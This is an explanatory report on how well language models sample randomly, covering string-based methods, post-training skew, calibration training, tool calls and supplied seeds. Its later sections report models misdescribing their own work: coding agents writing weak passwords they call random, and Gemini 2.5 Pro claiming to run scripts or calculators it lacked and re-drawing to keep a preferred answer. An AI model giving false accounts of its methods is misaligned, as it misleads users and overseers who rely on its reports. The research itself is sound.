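Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the code's random proposals by always proposing a 1 and measuring how often Llama accepted it. Its acceptance rate missed the intended rate by 0.12 on average. When they told the model how to calculate the acceptance probability correctly, the error rose to 0.18, almost as large as when it answered directly. The prompt's benefit without code therefore depended partly on the model getting the calculation wrong.

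### How random the strings are

The two string methods rely on the model writing strings that vary enough from call to call. Guo and colleagues asked six models for random 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, and collected 1,000 from each. All six used #, @, digits and certain letters much more often than other characters.

| Model | Characters used, out of 95 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap |
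|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.12 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.16 |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 0.20 |

A string can still be random enough for a draw if some characters appear more often than others. If each of its 16 characters were chosen independently from only 29 equally likely options, the string would have 78 bits of entropy, while shuffling four products requires fewer than 5 bits.

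Repeated strings are a bigger problem. When Guo and colleagues tested the one-string method on Qwen3.5-27B, many of its strings began with "K7mP9xQ2". They also counted how many strings in the two-string tests began with the same characters as another string. The table shows the counts before and after the model rearranged the characters.

| Model | Same first four characters | Same first eight | Same first four after rearranging |
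|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 26% | 5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If characters were independent, even a shared four-character opening would be rare among a few hundred strings. In the two-string method, the opening characters matter most because the first comparison decides which half of the range the final number falls in, and the first four comparisons narrow it to one sixteenth of the range. A sum gives every position equal weight, so a repeated opening does less harm if the rest of the string varies.

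The two strings in a pair aren't independent of each other either, because the model can read the first while it writes the second. Claude Opus 4.6's pairs had almost no characters in common, whereas independent strings with the same character frequencies would share roughly a quarter. After rearranging, the results were nearly balanced overall, with between 48.5% and 49.4% of the comparisons giving a 1. But Claude's final numbers still failed the uniformity test, which shows that balanced bits aren't enough if they follow a pattern.

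No formula can fix a lack of variety in the strings, because a fixed formula always turns the same string into the same result. If a model writes one string in 40% of calls, the order of headphones that string leads to will appear in at least 40% of calls, and changing the formula only changes which order it is. The result can therefore never have more entropy than the string. A model that wrote only eight different strings could produce at most eight of the 24 orders, with at most 3 bits of entropy instead of the 4.58 bits of a uniform choice among all 24.

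Rearranging the characters greatly reduced the repeats without breaking this rule. A fixed rearrangement wouldn't add any entropy, but the model writes each rearranged string as new text, and the sampler uses new random numbers to pick its tokens. Calculation errors can add some variety in the same way.

The rearranged strings were still worse than strings from Python's generator. Guo and colleagues tested the original, rearranged and Python strings on two distributions, running the comparisons in code so that arithmetic errors couldn't affect them. For uniform numbers, the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.34 with its original strings, 0.14 after rearranging and 0.055 with Python's strings. Python's strings gave the smallest gap for every model on both distributions.

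Misaki and Akiba conclude that reasoning alone can produce "high-entropy strings", which seems to contradict the entropy limit. They set the temperature to 0, so that the sampler made no random choices, and had a model write 100 strings in sequence with the earlier ones in its prompt. The longer the model reasoned, the harder the strings were to compress.

Compression software only looks for patterns within a text, though, and a text without patterns can still be predictable, like the printed table of fair coin flips. At a temperature of 0, running the same sequence again would produce the same 100 strings, unless small numerical differences on the server changed them. If an assistant began a new conversation with the same prompt for each shopper, it would write the same string each time, and every shopper would see the headphones in the same order.

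## The case for training models to sample correctly

Training can change a model's token probabilities so that it assigns close to 50% to each face when simply asked to flip a coin. Prompting methods only add steps to work around those probabilities. Training away the skew may be achievable, because models are usually far less skewed before post-training than after it.

### Before and after post-training

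The base version of OLMo-3-7B-Think spreads its probability over the digits 0 to 9 far more evenly than the post-trained version does. Gu, De and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of both this model and Qwen3-8B. The table gives the probability of each model's most probable digit and the total variation distance from an even split, calculated from the published probabilities.

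| Model | Favourite digit, base | Favourite digit, post-trained | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 14% | 69% | 0.11 | 0.65 |

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama-3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for an integer from 0 to 10. All five gave 7 most often, but the post-trained versions favoured it much more strongly, and their chi-square distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times the base model's or more. The least skewed of the four had received only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Every 70-billion-parameter version was more skewed than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

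When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one response, three of the four larger post-trained versions chose numbers more evenly than the base model did. But the post-trained versions' lists most often contained no repeats, which happens in about one fair list in 650. The base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as fair lists do.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee measured the skew after each stage of post-training in OLMo-2, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions. The average distance from five target distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports the same trend in the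 newer OLMo-3-7B, with its own measure of bias rising from 36% to 46% to 52% over the same three stages.

More training doesn't necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training the base model on trillions more tokens, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the weight change from supervised fine-tuning they applied to OLMo-2. The distance grew as they applied more of the change, reaching 0.41 when they applied 125% of it.

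These comparisons cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each stage builds on the last, so the comparisons don't show how much harm a stage would do alone. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested also missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30, so an assistant built on a base model would still sample badly.

### How rewards narrow the choice

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, point out that maximizing the average reward can put most of the probability on a single output. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and A is right 60% of the time. A model that answers A with probability x earns an average reward of

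0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which keeps rising until x reaches 1. The model does best by always answering A, which fits Yang and Zhang's suspicion about benchmark questions.

The same kind of reward can't correct a model's bias toward one number. If the scorer accepts any integer from 1 to 100, a model that always returns 42 gets the same full marks as one that draws fairly, because each answer is valid and the bias is visible only across many answers.

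Rewards can't be the whole explanation. According to its public description, Mistral-7B-v0.3 went through supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its distance in Jang and colleagues' test still rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its examples. If those examples contain few random draws, or too many 7s, the model can't learn the right frequencies from them. This is a plausible cause, but the Mistral comparison doesn't test it.

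### Training on the right probabilities

If the examples are the problem, better ones should help. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of fine-tuning on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts ask for one number from a named distribution.

*Soft-target* training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the model must choose a number from 1 to 24, which is enough to select one of the 24 orders of four products, and writes one digit per token. Each number should have a probability of 1/24. Eleven of the numbers start with 1 (1 itself and 10 to 19), six start with 2, and each digit from 3 to 9 starts only one. The targets are therefore:

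| Text so far | Correct probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1" 11/24, "2" 6/24, each of "3" to "9" 1/24 |
| 1 | Stop 1/11, each of "0" to "9" 1/11 |
| 2 | Stop 1/6, each of "0" to "4" 1/6 |
| Any other digit, or two digits | Stop 1 |

The probability of 17 is then 11/24 × 1/11 × 1 = 1/24, as required. In general, a token's target probability is the total probability of the answers that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all answers still possible.

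Training reduces the gap between these targets q and the model's probabilities π, measured by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ q log(q/π), which is 0 when the two match. If the model put 90% on "1", 3% on "2" and 1% on each of the other digits, the divergence for the first token would be 0.64.

*Hard-target* training is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Code draws an answer from the target distribution, and the model trains on it as if it were the correct one. The code makes a new draw each time the prompt is repeated, so the model sees each answer about as often as it should give it. The penalty for each answer is −log π, where π is the probability the model gave it. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that puts 60% on heads and 1.85 for one that puts 99% on heads. The average penalty is lowest when the model matches the coin, whereas the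 reward for correct answers was highest when the model always gave the same answer.

Both methods are cheap. On four data-centre GPUs, the median training run took 1.8 minutes with soft targets and 18 minutes with hard ones.

### Results on unfamiliar requests

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on 24 families of distributions and kept another 12 for testing, including one with four peaks. They made 1,000 separate calls per prompt and measured error as the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the target, divided by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target. Both training methods reduced this error on the test families, typically by a factor of two to four, and performed about equally well.

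The models also answered 102 open requests, such as naming a random city or animal, 100 times each. They wrote 1,000 medical quiz questions with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over four positions. The table shows five of the 12 models before and after hard-target training. The general score combines five short benchmarks.

| Model | Error on new distributions | Different answers to open requests | Distance from even answer positions | General score |
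|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 → 0.17 | 23% → 30% | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 → 0.12 | 11% → 36% | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 → 0.12 | 6% → 30% | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 → 0.19 | 36% → 18% | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 → 0.11 | 36% → 77% | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.46 → 0.39 |

(A few enormous numbers account for most of Llama's initial error of 5.17.)

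The improvement on new distributions is large, but the trained models are still much less accurate than a random-number generator, which would have an error of about 0.01 with 1,000 draws from a bell curve. The models did better when only the parameters were new, where hard-target training brought the error to about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.06 for Gemma-3-27B.

Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers after training when asked for a random city or animal. This variety is useful, but it is harder to interpret because the request doesn't state how likely each answer should be. Asking for a random city could mean that every city should be equally likely, or that large ones should be more likely, so the test can't show that the models chose cities with the right probabilities.

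The quiz questions have a clear target and are closer to the problem of ordering four pairs of headphones. A random number generator would miss an even split by about 0.02 over 1,000 questions. GPT-OSS-20B came fairly close to that, but most of the other models didn't, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse. With soft targets, seven models also produced fewer questions in the required format.

Of the models' other abilities, arithmetic declined most. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell substantially, while average scores on three of the other four benchmarks rose slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may make models less likely to work through a problem. Smaller models generally lost more, and some larger models improved overall.

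### Rewarding answers that come up too rarely

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to sample, provided the reward depends on how often each answer comes up. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) adapts GRPO, a common method in which the model answers the same prompt many times. Training raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

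An obvious approach is to score the whole group by how well it matches the target. But then every answer in the group has the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. Splitting the answers into four subgroups with separate scores didn't lower the typical error on the training targets either. Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer its own reward, which they call the *witness advantage*:

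2 × (q − f)

Here q is the answer's target probability, and f is its share among the other answers in the group.

Suppose a model chooses which of four pairs of headphones (A, B, C or D) to list first, each with a target probability of 25%. In nine attempts, it picks A five times, B twice and C twice. For each A, four of the other eight answers are also A, so the reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.5. For each B or C, one of the other eight matches, so the reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25. Training therefore makes A less likely and B and C more likely. D never came up, so training can't encourage it directly until it appears in a later group. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, where an option with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about 6% of groups.

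Before GRPO subtracts the group's average, the expected update provably reduces the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the targets. Subtracting the average adds a small bias. With groups of 64, this bias shifts the distribution that training aims for by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. A simpler version that used only the sign, rewarding answers that were too rare and penalizing those that were too common, worked equally well on most targets but failed on distributions with many unlikely outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a target of 0.1% looks too rare whenever it is missing and too common once it appears twice. The simpler version therefore pushes its probability towards about 1.1%.

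Arabi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for about an hour on a single GPU. The prompts described 80 targets from five families, such as biased coins. The researchers measured error as the total variation distance minus the amount a perfect sampler would show by chance. The median error on the training targets, excluding one family with many rare outcomes, fell from 0.477 to 0.101.

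The table compares this method with cross-entropy training, which trains the model directly on the stated probabilities, much as soft targets do. The first row again leaves out the family with many rare outcomes.

| Measure | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Median error, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
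| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training was more accurate close to its training data, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. The witness advantage largely avoided that damage, but its error on new families was still 0.376, and a typical target in those families had improved by only about a third.

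Results were better in a separate run on tasks with at most six options, such as drawing balls from an urn or answering a survey in stated proportions. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that the model hadn't trained on. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, training removed 56% to 69%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 percentage points.

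A model with a low average error can still have a large relative error. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a 67.8% probability, and training reduced this to 4.1%. The distance from the target is then 0.036, but heads would still come up about eight times as often as it should.

Puri and colleagues also use reinforcement learning on distributions, but they use it to train a model to write several possible answers, such as three diagnoses, with its confidence in each. This gives the user a distribution, but an answer still has to be sampled from it. The confidences also estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, which isn't the same as how often an assistant should choose it.

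### Whether the training carries over

The strongest objection to all these methods is that the reported accuracy is an average or median over the prompts the researchers tested, and it may be lower for a new prompt, language or set of options. Unlike a shuffling function, a trained model still computes new probabilities from every word of the request.

The tests leave large gaps in the evidence that an assistant would sample reliably. Baldelli and colleagues' prompts are all in English, and GPT 5.1's coin flips showed that changing the language can have a large effect. Both groups trained models to answer directly, without the long reasoning traces that many current assistants write. Neither group trained a model to put a whole list in random order.

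Sampling settings can also undo the training. Baldelli and colleagues trained and tested at a temperature of 1, but the recommended setting for Qwen3 is 0.6. Suppose a model has learned to pick each number from 1 to 24 with the correct probability of 4.2%. At 0.6, the probability that the first token is "1" rises from 46% to 67%, so each of the eleven numbers that start with 1 comes up 6.1% of the time, and each number from 3 to 9 only 1.2% of the time.

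Supporters of training can answer that the models improved on requests they had never seen, which a model that had only memorized its training prompts wouldn't do. When Baldelli and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways, each trained model they checked did better on its worst wording than the original model did on its best. Arabi and colleagues' model improved on new tasks, and even on prompts that didn't state the probabilities.

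That is good evidence that models can learn a general skill, but the skill weakens as tasks differ more from the training data. Arabi and colleagues removed 79% of the error on the training targets, 67% on new parameters and 36% on new families. A developer has no obvious way to tell how much a user's request differs from the training data, and so no obvious way to predict how large the error will be.

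Baldelli and colleagues say that a pseudorandom number generator is exact and uses less compute when the distribution is written down. They see training as useful when the target is only implicit and nobody can list the valid answers beforehand. Their advice therefore favours using code to choose among four known pairs of headphones.

A much harder test could change that conclusion. Independent testers would take a trained assistant at its normal settings, with reasoning on, and request draws in languages, wordings and option sets that its developers hadn't seen, including complete shuffles. They would report results for the worst prompts as well as the average. Detecting a shift of two percentage points in how often one of four products comes first takes about 3,700 separate lists per prompt, so the test would be expensive but feasible. The objection about new prompts would mostly stop mattering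 in practice if even the worst prompts were no further from their targets than a random-number generator would be by chance, and the model kept its other abilities. If some ordinary rewording made the model strongly favour one option again, developers would have to keep measuring every prompt they use, as they do now.

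## When the model and the code share the task

Many assistants can run code or call other software while they answer. If a shopper pastes in a list of four pairs of headphones and asks for it in random order, such an assistant can use a random-number generator, even though its developer never planned for that request.

Even when external code makes the random choice, the model has to identify that the task needs one and call the tool. The tool has to return a value that varies from one request to the next, and the model then has to apply that value correctly and report the result.

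Occasional failures to use the tool can skew the results noticeably. Suppose the model skips the tool in 10% of requests and always puts headphones A first in those lists. A then comes first in 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5% of all lists, instead of the 25% expected if the model always used the tool.

### Noticing that a draw is needed

Software developers often need new passwords, which should be chosen at random. In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the security company Irregular describes how passwords are generated by coding agents, which are assistants that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Irregular tested several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI. All of them could produce a secure password with a one-line command.

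The coding agents didn't always use a generator to make passwords. Claude Code usually wrote the password itself with Opus 4.5 and usually called a generator with the newer Opus 4.6. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator, but several times it wrote a password without running any tool and described the password in its reasoning as strong and random.

The wording of the request also affected whether the agents used code. When Irregular changed "Please generate a password" to "Please suggest a password", Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Gemini-CLI switched from running a generator to writing the password themselves. Most users wouldn't expect those two requests to produce different kinds of password.

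The user may not be able to tell which method the agent used. In one example, Claude Code reasoned that the request was simple and needed no tools, but didn't say so in its answer. GPT-5.2-Codex planned to confirm its approach with the user, then asked only about the password's length and characters. The passwords are much easier to guess than they look.

An agent may need a password even when the request doesn't mention one. Irregular found that some agents often generated passwords securely when told to set up a "secure" MariaDB server, a type of database. When the request left out "secure" and then asked for a root user, the agent might write the password itself. Similarly, if a user lists the headphones and says "compare these without favouring any of them", the model has to work out that it needs a random order, because the request doesn't say so as "put these in random order" would.

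Irregular's examples show that an agent with a suitable tool may not use it, and that small changes in wording can affect the decision. Irregular gives no rates for these choices, only words such as "usually" and "sometimes". It is also a security company with a commercial interest in drawing attention to weaknesses. Newer models may behave differently, as Opus 4.6 did.

A developer can instruct the agent to use a generator every time. Irregular recommends this, but only as a supplement to technical controls that block or replace passwords the agent writes itself.

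### Getting a value that varies

A model that runs code can still get the same "random" number repeatedly. Gu, De and colleagues gave Gemini models a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that runs code the model writes, and told them they could use it for sampling. The models wrote short Python programs that picked a digit from 0 to 9 with the standard random functions. The programs were correct, but the digits were heavily skewed across separate calls.

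The programs didn't set a seed, which is normally fine because Python gets one from the operating system. The researchers suspect, but didn't confirm, that the sandbox had already set a fixed seed. This could happen, for example, if a service started every sandbox from a saved copy of a running Python process. If the random number generator in that copy was already seeded, every sandbox would produce the same numbers.

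The researchers then told the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed the instruction well, and its draws became reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash sometimes left out the line that set the seed, and their results stayed skewed to different degrees.

Two programs that seed from the clock get the same seed if they read the same time. Gu, De and colleagues warn that skews could return when many calls run almost simultaneously, though they report no measurements of this. The risk depends on the precision of the clock reading. If the model rounds the time to whole seconds, 50 shoppers who ask during the same second all get the headphones in the same order. Getting fresh random bytes from the operating system avoids relying on the clock.

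A model can also fix the seed itself. When asked for 1,024 random digits, Qwen3-32B wrote a program that set the seed to 42, with a comment giving reproducibility as the reason. It had no tool for running code in that test, so the program never ran. Programmers often fix the seed so they can repeat an experiment exactly, but an assistant that ran this program for every user would give them all the same list.

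### Converting a supplied number

Seed injection doesn't require a sandbox, and the model only has to turn the supplied value into a choice. Gu, De and colleagues supplied numbers between 0 and 1 and asked for several kinds of result.

In one example, the model had to choose a direction, with probabilities of 0.2 for left, 0.4 for right, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for down. The supplied number was 0.3366. Qwen3-32B added up the probabilities in order to divide the line from 0 to 1 into ranges:

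| Direction | Range |
|---|---|
| Left | 0 to 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Up | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Down | 0.9 to 1 |

The number fell in the second range, so the model answered "right". Sampling code uses the same procedure to pick a token. For an equal choice among seven colours, the model multiplied the supplied number by seven and rounded down.

The bell curve is harder because the model has to find the point with a given share of the curve below it, and no simple formula gives that point. Qwen3-32B was given the number 0.02501 and a curve with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. It started from the fact that about 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, made a small correction and answered −24.9598, which is correct to four decimal places.

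The table gives p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes on the digits 0 to 9 and on a standard bell curve. A p-value below 0.05 is a fail.

| Parameters (billions) | Digits | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four largest models have the same p-value for the digits, 0.23, which would be unlikely if each had made its own mistakes. They probably all received the same random numbers and converted nearly every one correctly, so they gave almost identical digits. If so, the p-value mainly describes the supplied numbers.

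The same reasoning suggests that the bell-curve conversions weren't perfect. A correct conversion keeps each number at the same percentile, so it can't change the result of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If the three models that passed had converted the same numbers without errors, their p-values would have matched. The p-values differ, which suggests errors too small for the test to detect.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B failed on these targets without a supplied number. They could do the calculation, so they failed because they lacked a random number to start from.

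An assistant could use the easier kind of conversion to put four pairs of headphones in order. It would multiply 0.6394 by 24, the number of possible orders, to get 15.35, and round down to 15. Counting from zero, that is the sixteenth order alphabetically: C, B, D, A. Gu, De and colleagues didn't test whole orderings, and a model might get the sixteenth order wrong.

### When one number has to make several choices

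An answer often needs more than one draw. Suppose an assistant must choose one of four products and one of four colours, and uses the random number 0.6394 for both. It will pick the third product and the third colour. Any other number would also give matching positions, so only four of the 16 combinations can occur, even though each product and each colour is equally likely.

A careful model can get two choices out of one number. Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to draw from a mixture of two bell curves, the first with a probability of 0.4 and the second with 0.6. The model used 0.6394 to select the second curve, which covers the range from 0.4 to 1. It then measured how far into that range the number fell:

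(0.6394 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.399

If the original number is uniform, this new one is also uniform between 0 and 1, whichever curve the model selected, so it could be used for the second draw. If the number of choices is known in advance, the application can avoid the extra arithmetic by supplying a separate number for each.

Misaki and Akiba supplied a random string instead of a number. They had DeepSeek-R1 choose among 2 to 64 words, either with equal probabilities or with one word more likely than the rest. A fresh external string improved its choices in both cases. When the probabilities were uneven, a string the model wrote itself worked even better. They suggest that the model can write strings whose length and type are easier for it to use.

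They also warn that a reasoning model may make up the calculation without using the string, and recommend prompting it to write out the steps. A model can therefore receive a random value and produce a plausible explanation of how the value was used, but still choose the answer some other way.

### Running a generator by hand

A model without tools can also carry out a generator's arithmetic in its reasoning, if the prompt supplies the code and a seed. Gu, De and colleagues used a simple generator that multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345, divides by 2³¹ and keeps the remainder. The last digit of the remainder is the random digit. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a seed of 1000:

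1,103,515,245 × 1000 + 12,345 = 1,103,515,257,345

Dividing by 2³¹ leaves a remainder of 1,856,145,921, so the answer is 1. The researchers compared the models' answers with the generator's real output. A digit had to match exactly, and a number between 0 and 1 had to be within 0.01.

| Model | Correct digits | Correct numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% |
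| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% |

The models did far worse at simulating draws from a bell curve, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5%. That task needs two random numbers, and the generator uses the first remainder as the starting point for the second. The model then has to multiply two numbers of nine or ten digits each, and it usually makes a mistake.

High accuracy doesn't make the draws random, though. For both kinds of uniform draw, the samples from Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the target too evenly, with p-values that rounded to 1.00. A random sample would reach that only about once in 200 tests. The paper's suggested seed is each sample's position in the series plus a constant, and its printed examples fit that pattern. With consecutive seeds, this generator's digits alternate between odd and even, and its decimal output increases by 0.5139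 each time, starting again from 0 after it reaches 1. For example, seeds starting at 1000 give 0.864, 0.378, 0.892 and 0.406.

Running the same generator in ordinary code with these seeds would produce the same pattern. The test therefore shows that models can follow a generator's instructions, but it can't show that their draws are independent. When the researchers told models to make up their own seeds, the models favoured certain seeds and the skew returned.

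When Qwen3-14B had to pick a random letter without being given a number, it chose 1234 as a seed, squared it, took the middle four digits and converted them into the letter M. The arithmetic was correct, but the model will give M every time it starts this procedure with 1234.

Simulating a generator is also slow and takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write out a long multiplication that a computer does almost instantly. An application that can put a fresh seed in the prompt could put the finished draw there instead.

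### Tool calls and supplied strings compared

Misaki and Akiba also compared seed injection with tool calls in their test of 100 open-ended requests. For seed injection, each prompt included a new 24-character string from a pseudorandom number generator. For tool calls, they gave DeepSeek-R1 two functions, one for random integers and one for random strings, and told it to use them whenever it needed randomness. The table shows the average number of distinct answers in eight attempts, for all 100 requests and for two of the categories.

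| Source of randomness | All requests | Product recommendations | Random category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.70 | 4.14 | 6.07 |
| String in the prompt | 6.00 | 6.43 | 6.67 |
| Tool calls | 5.72 | 6.71 | 5.73 |
| String written by the model | 6.19 | 5.86 | 6.87 |

Tool calls produced more variety than the ordinary prompt overall, but less in the category for random answers, where a random-number tool should help most. Misaki and Akiba report that calls often failed because the model used the wrong function name or arguments. They attribute these failures to the difficulty of using custom tools first introduced in the prompt.

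In their view, supplying a single string makes it harder for the model to use randomness repeatedly. Tool calls allow this in principle, but the surrounding software has to run each call and send the result back to the model in another request. That adds work and makes it harder to use services that process many prompts in one batch.

Both external methods beat the model's own string on product recommendations, the category closest to the headphones. But the averages are all multiples of one seventh, so the category probably contains only seven requests, too few to settle which method is best.

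The comparison also measures how varied the answers were, not whether each one appeared with the right probability. It covers one model from 2025, using functions made for the experiment. It shows that tool calls can fail for mundane reasons, but not how often they fail in current assistants, many of which have had far more training with tools.

### Reports of draws that never happened

A model may describe using a tool it doesn't have. When Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits, one published summary of its reasoning describes running a Python script without a seed "to ensure a completely random set of samples" and includes the words "generation complete". The model could not run scripts in this test, and its digits soon fall into repeating blocks.

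In another summary, the same model says that it called an internal random-number generator and got a 7. It then tries again, gets a 1, and decides to answer 7. Even with a real generator, choosing between results would make the draw unfair. Suppose a model shuffles the four headphones properly but shuffles once more whenever A isn't first. A then comes first with probability

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16

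or about 44%, although every shuffle was fair.

A model can also give an accurate answer but a false account of how it got it. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted a supplied number, 0.0686, into a value on a standard bell curve, −1.48581, and attributed the result to "a statistical calculator or software". The prompt hadn't offered either, but the answer was within 0.001 of the correct value. A model's mention of a tool therefore doesn't show that it used one, even when the result is accurate.

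These are single responses that the researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how common such claims are. Any particular claim can be confirmed or ruled out using the software that runs the tools, because that software receives the calls and returns the results.

### Which steps to leave to the model

The evidence favours leaving the model as few of the three steps as possible. The table shows who handles each step under four arrangements.

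| Arrangement | Notices that a draw is needed | Makes the draw | Turns it into an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application shuffles the list | Developer | Code | Code |
| Model calls a shuffling tool | Model | Code | Code |
| Model calls a random-number tool | Model | Code | Model |
| Application puts a number in the prompt | Developer, but the model must use it | Code | Model |

A shop that always presents several products can shuffle them in its application code. For requests the developer didn't anticipate, a shuffling tool is better than a random-number tool. The model passes it the list, receives the items in their final order and only has to copy that order into its answer. The developer can set up the tool's generator once, instead of relying on the model to write a new program and seed it correctly each time. The software can also reject a second shuffle of the same list and check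 that the answer matches the tool's result.

Supplying a number in the prompt makes sense when the model can't call tools but the application can change the prompt. Models of about 8 billion parameters or more handled the simple conversions well in these tests. Asking a model to simulate a generator has no clear advantage over either method.

Recognizing that a request calls for a random choice remains the weakest step, and the one with the least data. A useful test would give current assistants a working shuffling tool and make hundreds of requests in different wordings, some that ask for a random order and some that only imply one. The tool's log would show how often each assistant used it, and comparing the log with the answers would show how often the assistant kept to the result. An assistant that skipped the tool 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of using it for all of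 300 requests. Using it every time would therefore be fairly good evidence that an assistant skips the tool less than 1% of the time, but only for the wordings in the test.

To check separately for fixed seeds, testers could start 1,000 new sandboxes, some at the same moment, and have each return a random 64-bit number. If the seeds differ, the chance of even one match is less than one in a trillion, so a single repeat would reveal a shared seed. Gu, De and colleagues used single digits, which repeat often even when the generator works.

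If assistants passed both tests on requests in ordinary wording, a developer could reasonably leave unplanned random draws to the model and its tool. If assistants still used different methods for "suggest an order" and "generate an order", the application would have to detect such requests itself or require a tool call before displaying the answer.

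## How the choice can be predicted or rigged

Someone who wants to profit from a random choice can predict it or rig it. Predicting it means guessing the outcome without changing it, as a gambler does by betting on a bent coin. This requires only knowledge, which anyone may gain by watching past draws or running the same model. Rigging means changing the outcome or its probabilities, for example by swapping a fair coin for a bent one, so it requires some control over the process.

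### Guarding four servers

Gu, De and colleagues describe a security agent that picks one of four servers, A to D, to inspect on each request. An attacker watches the agent, then attacks one server, and fails only if the agent is inspecting it. The setup comes from *Stackelberg security games*, in which a defender settles on a set of probabilities and an attacker who knows them chooses the best target.

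If the agent inspects server i with probability pᵢ, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The attacker does best by choosing the least inspected server, which gives a success rate of

maxᵢ (1 − pᵢ) = 1 − minᵢ pᵢ

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/4, and the attacker's success rate can't be less than 75%. The agent can hold it to 75% only by inspecting each server with equal probability. If the agent inspects one server more often, it has to inspect another less often, and the attacker will choose that one.

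Each model was instructed to select each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit it. Over 1,024 separate calls per model, the best attack would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%.

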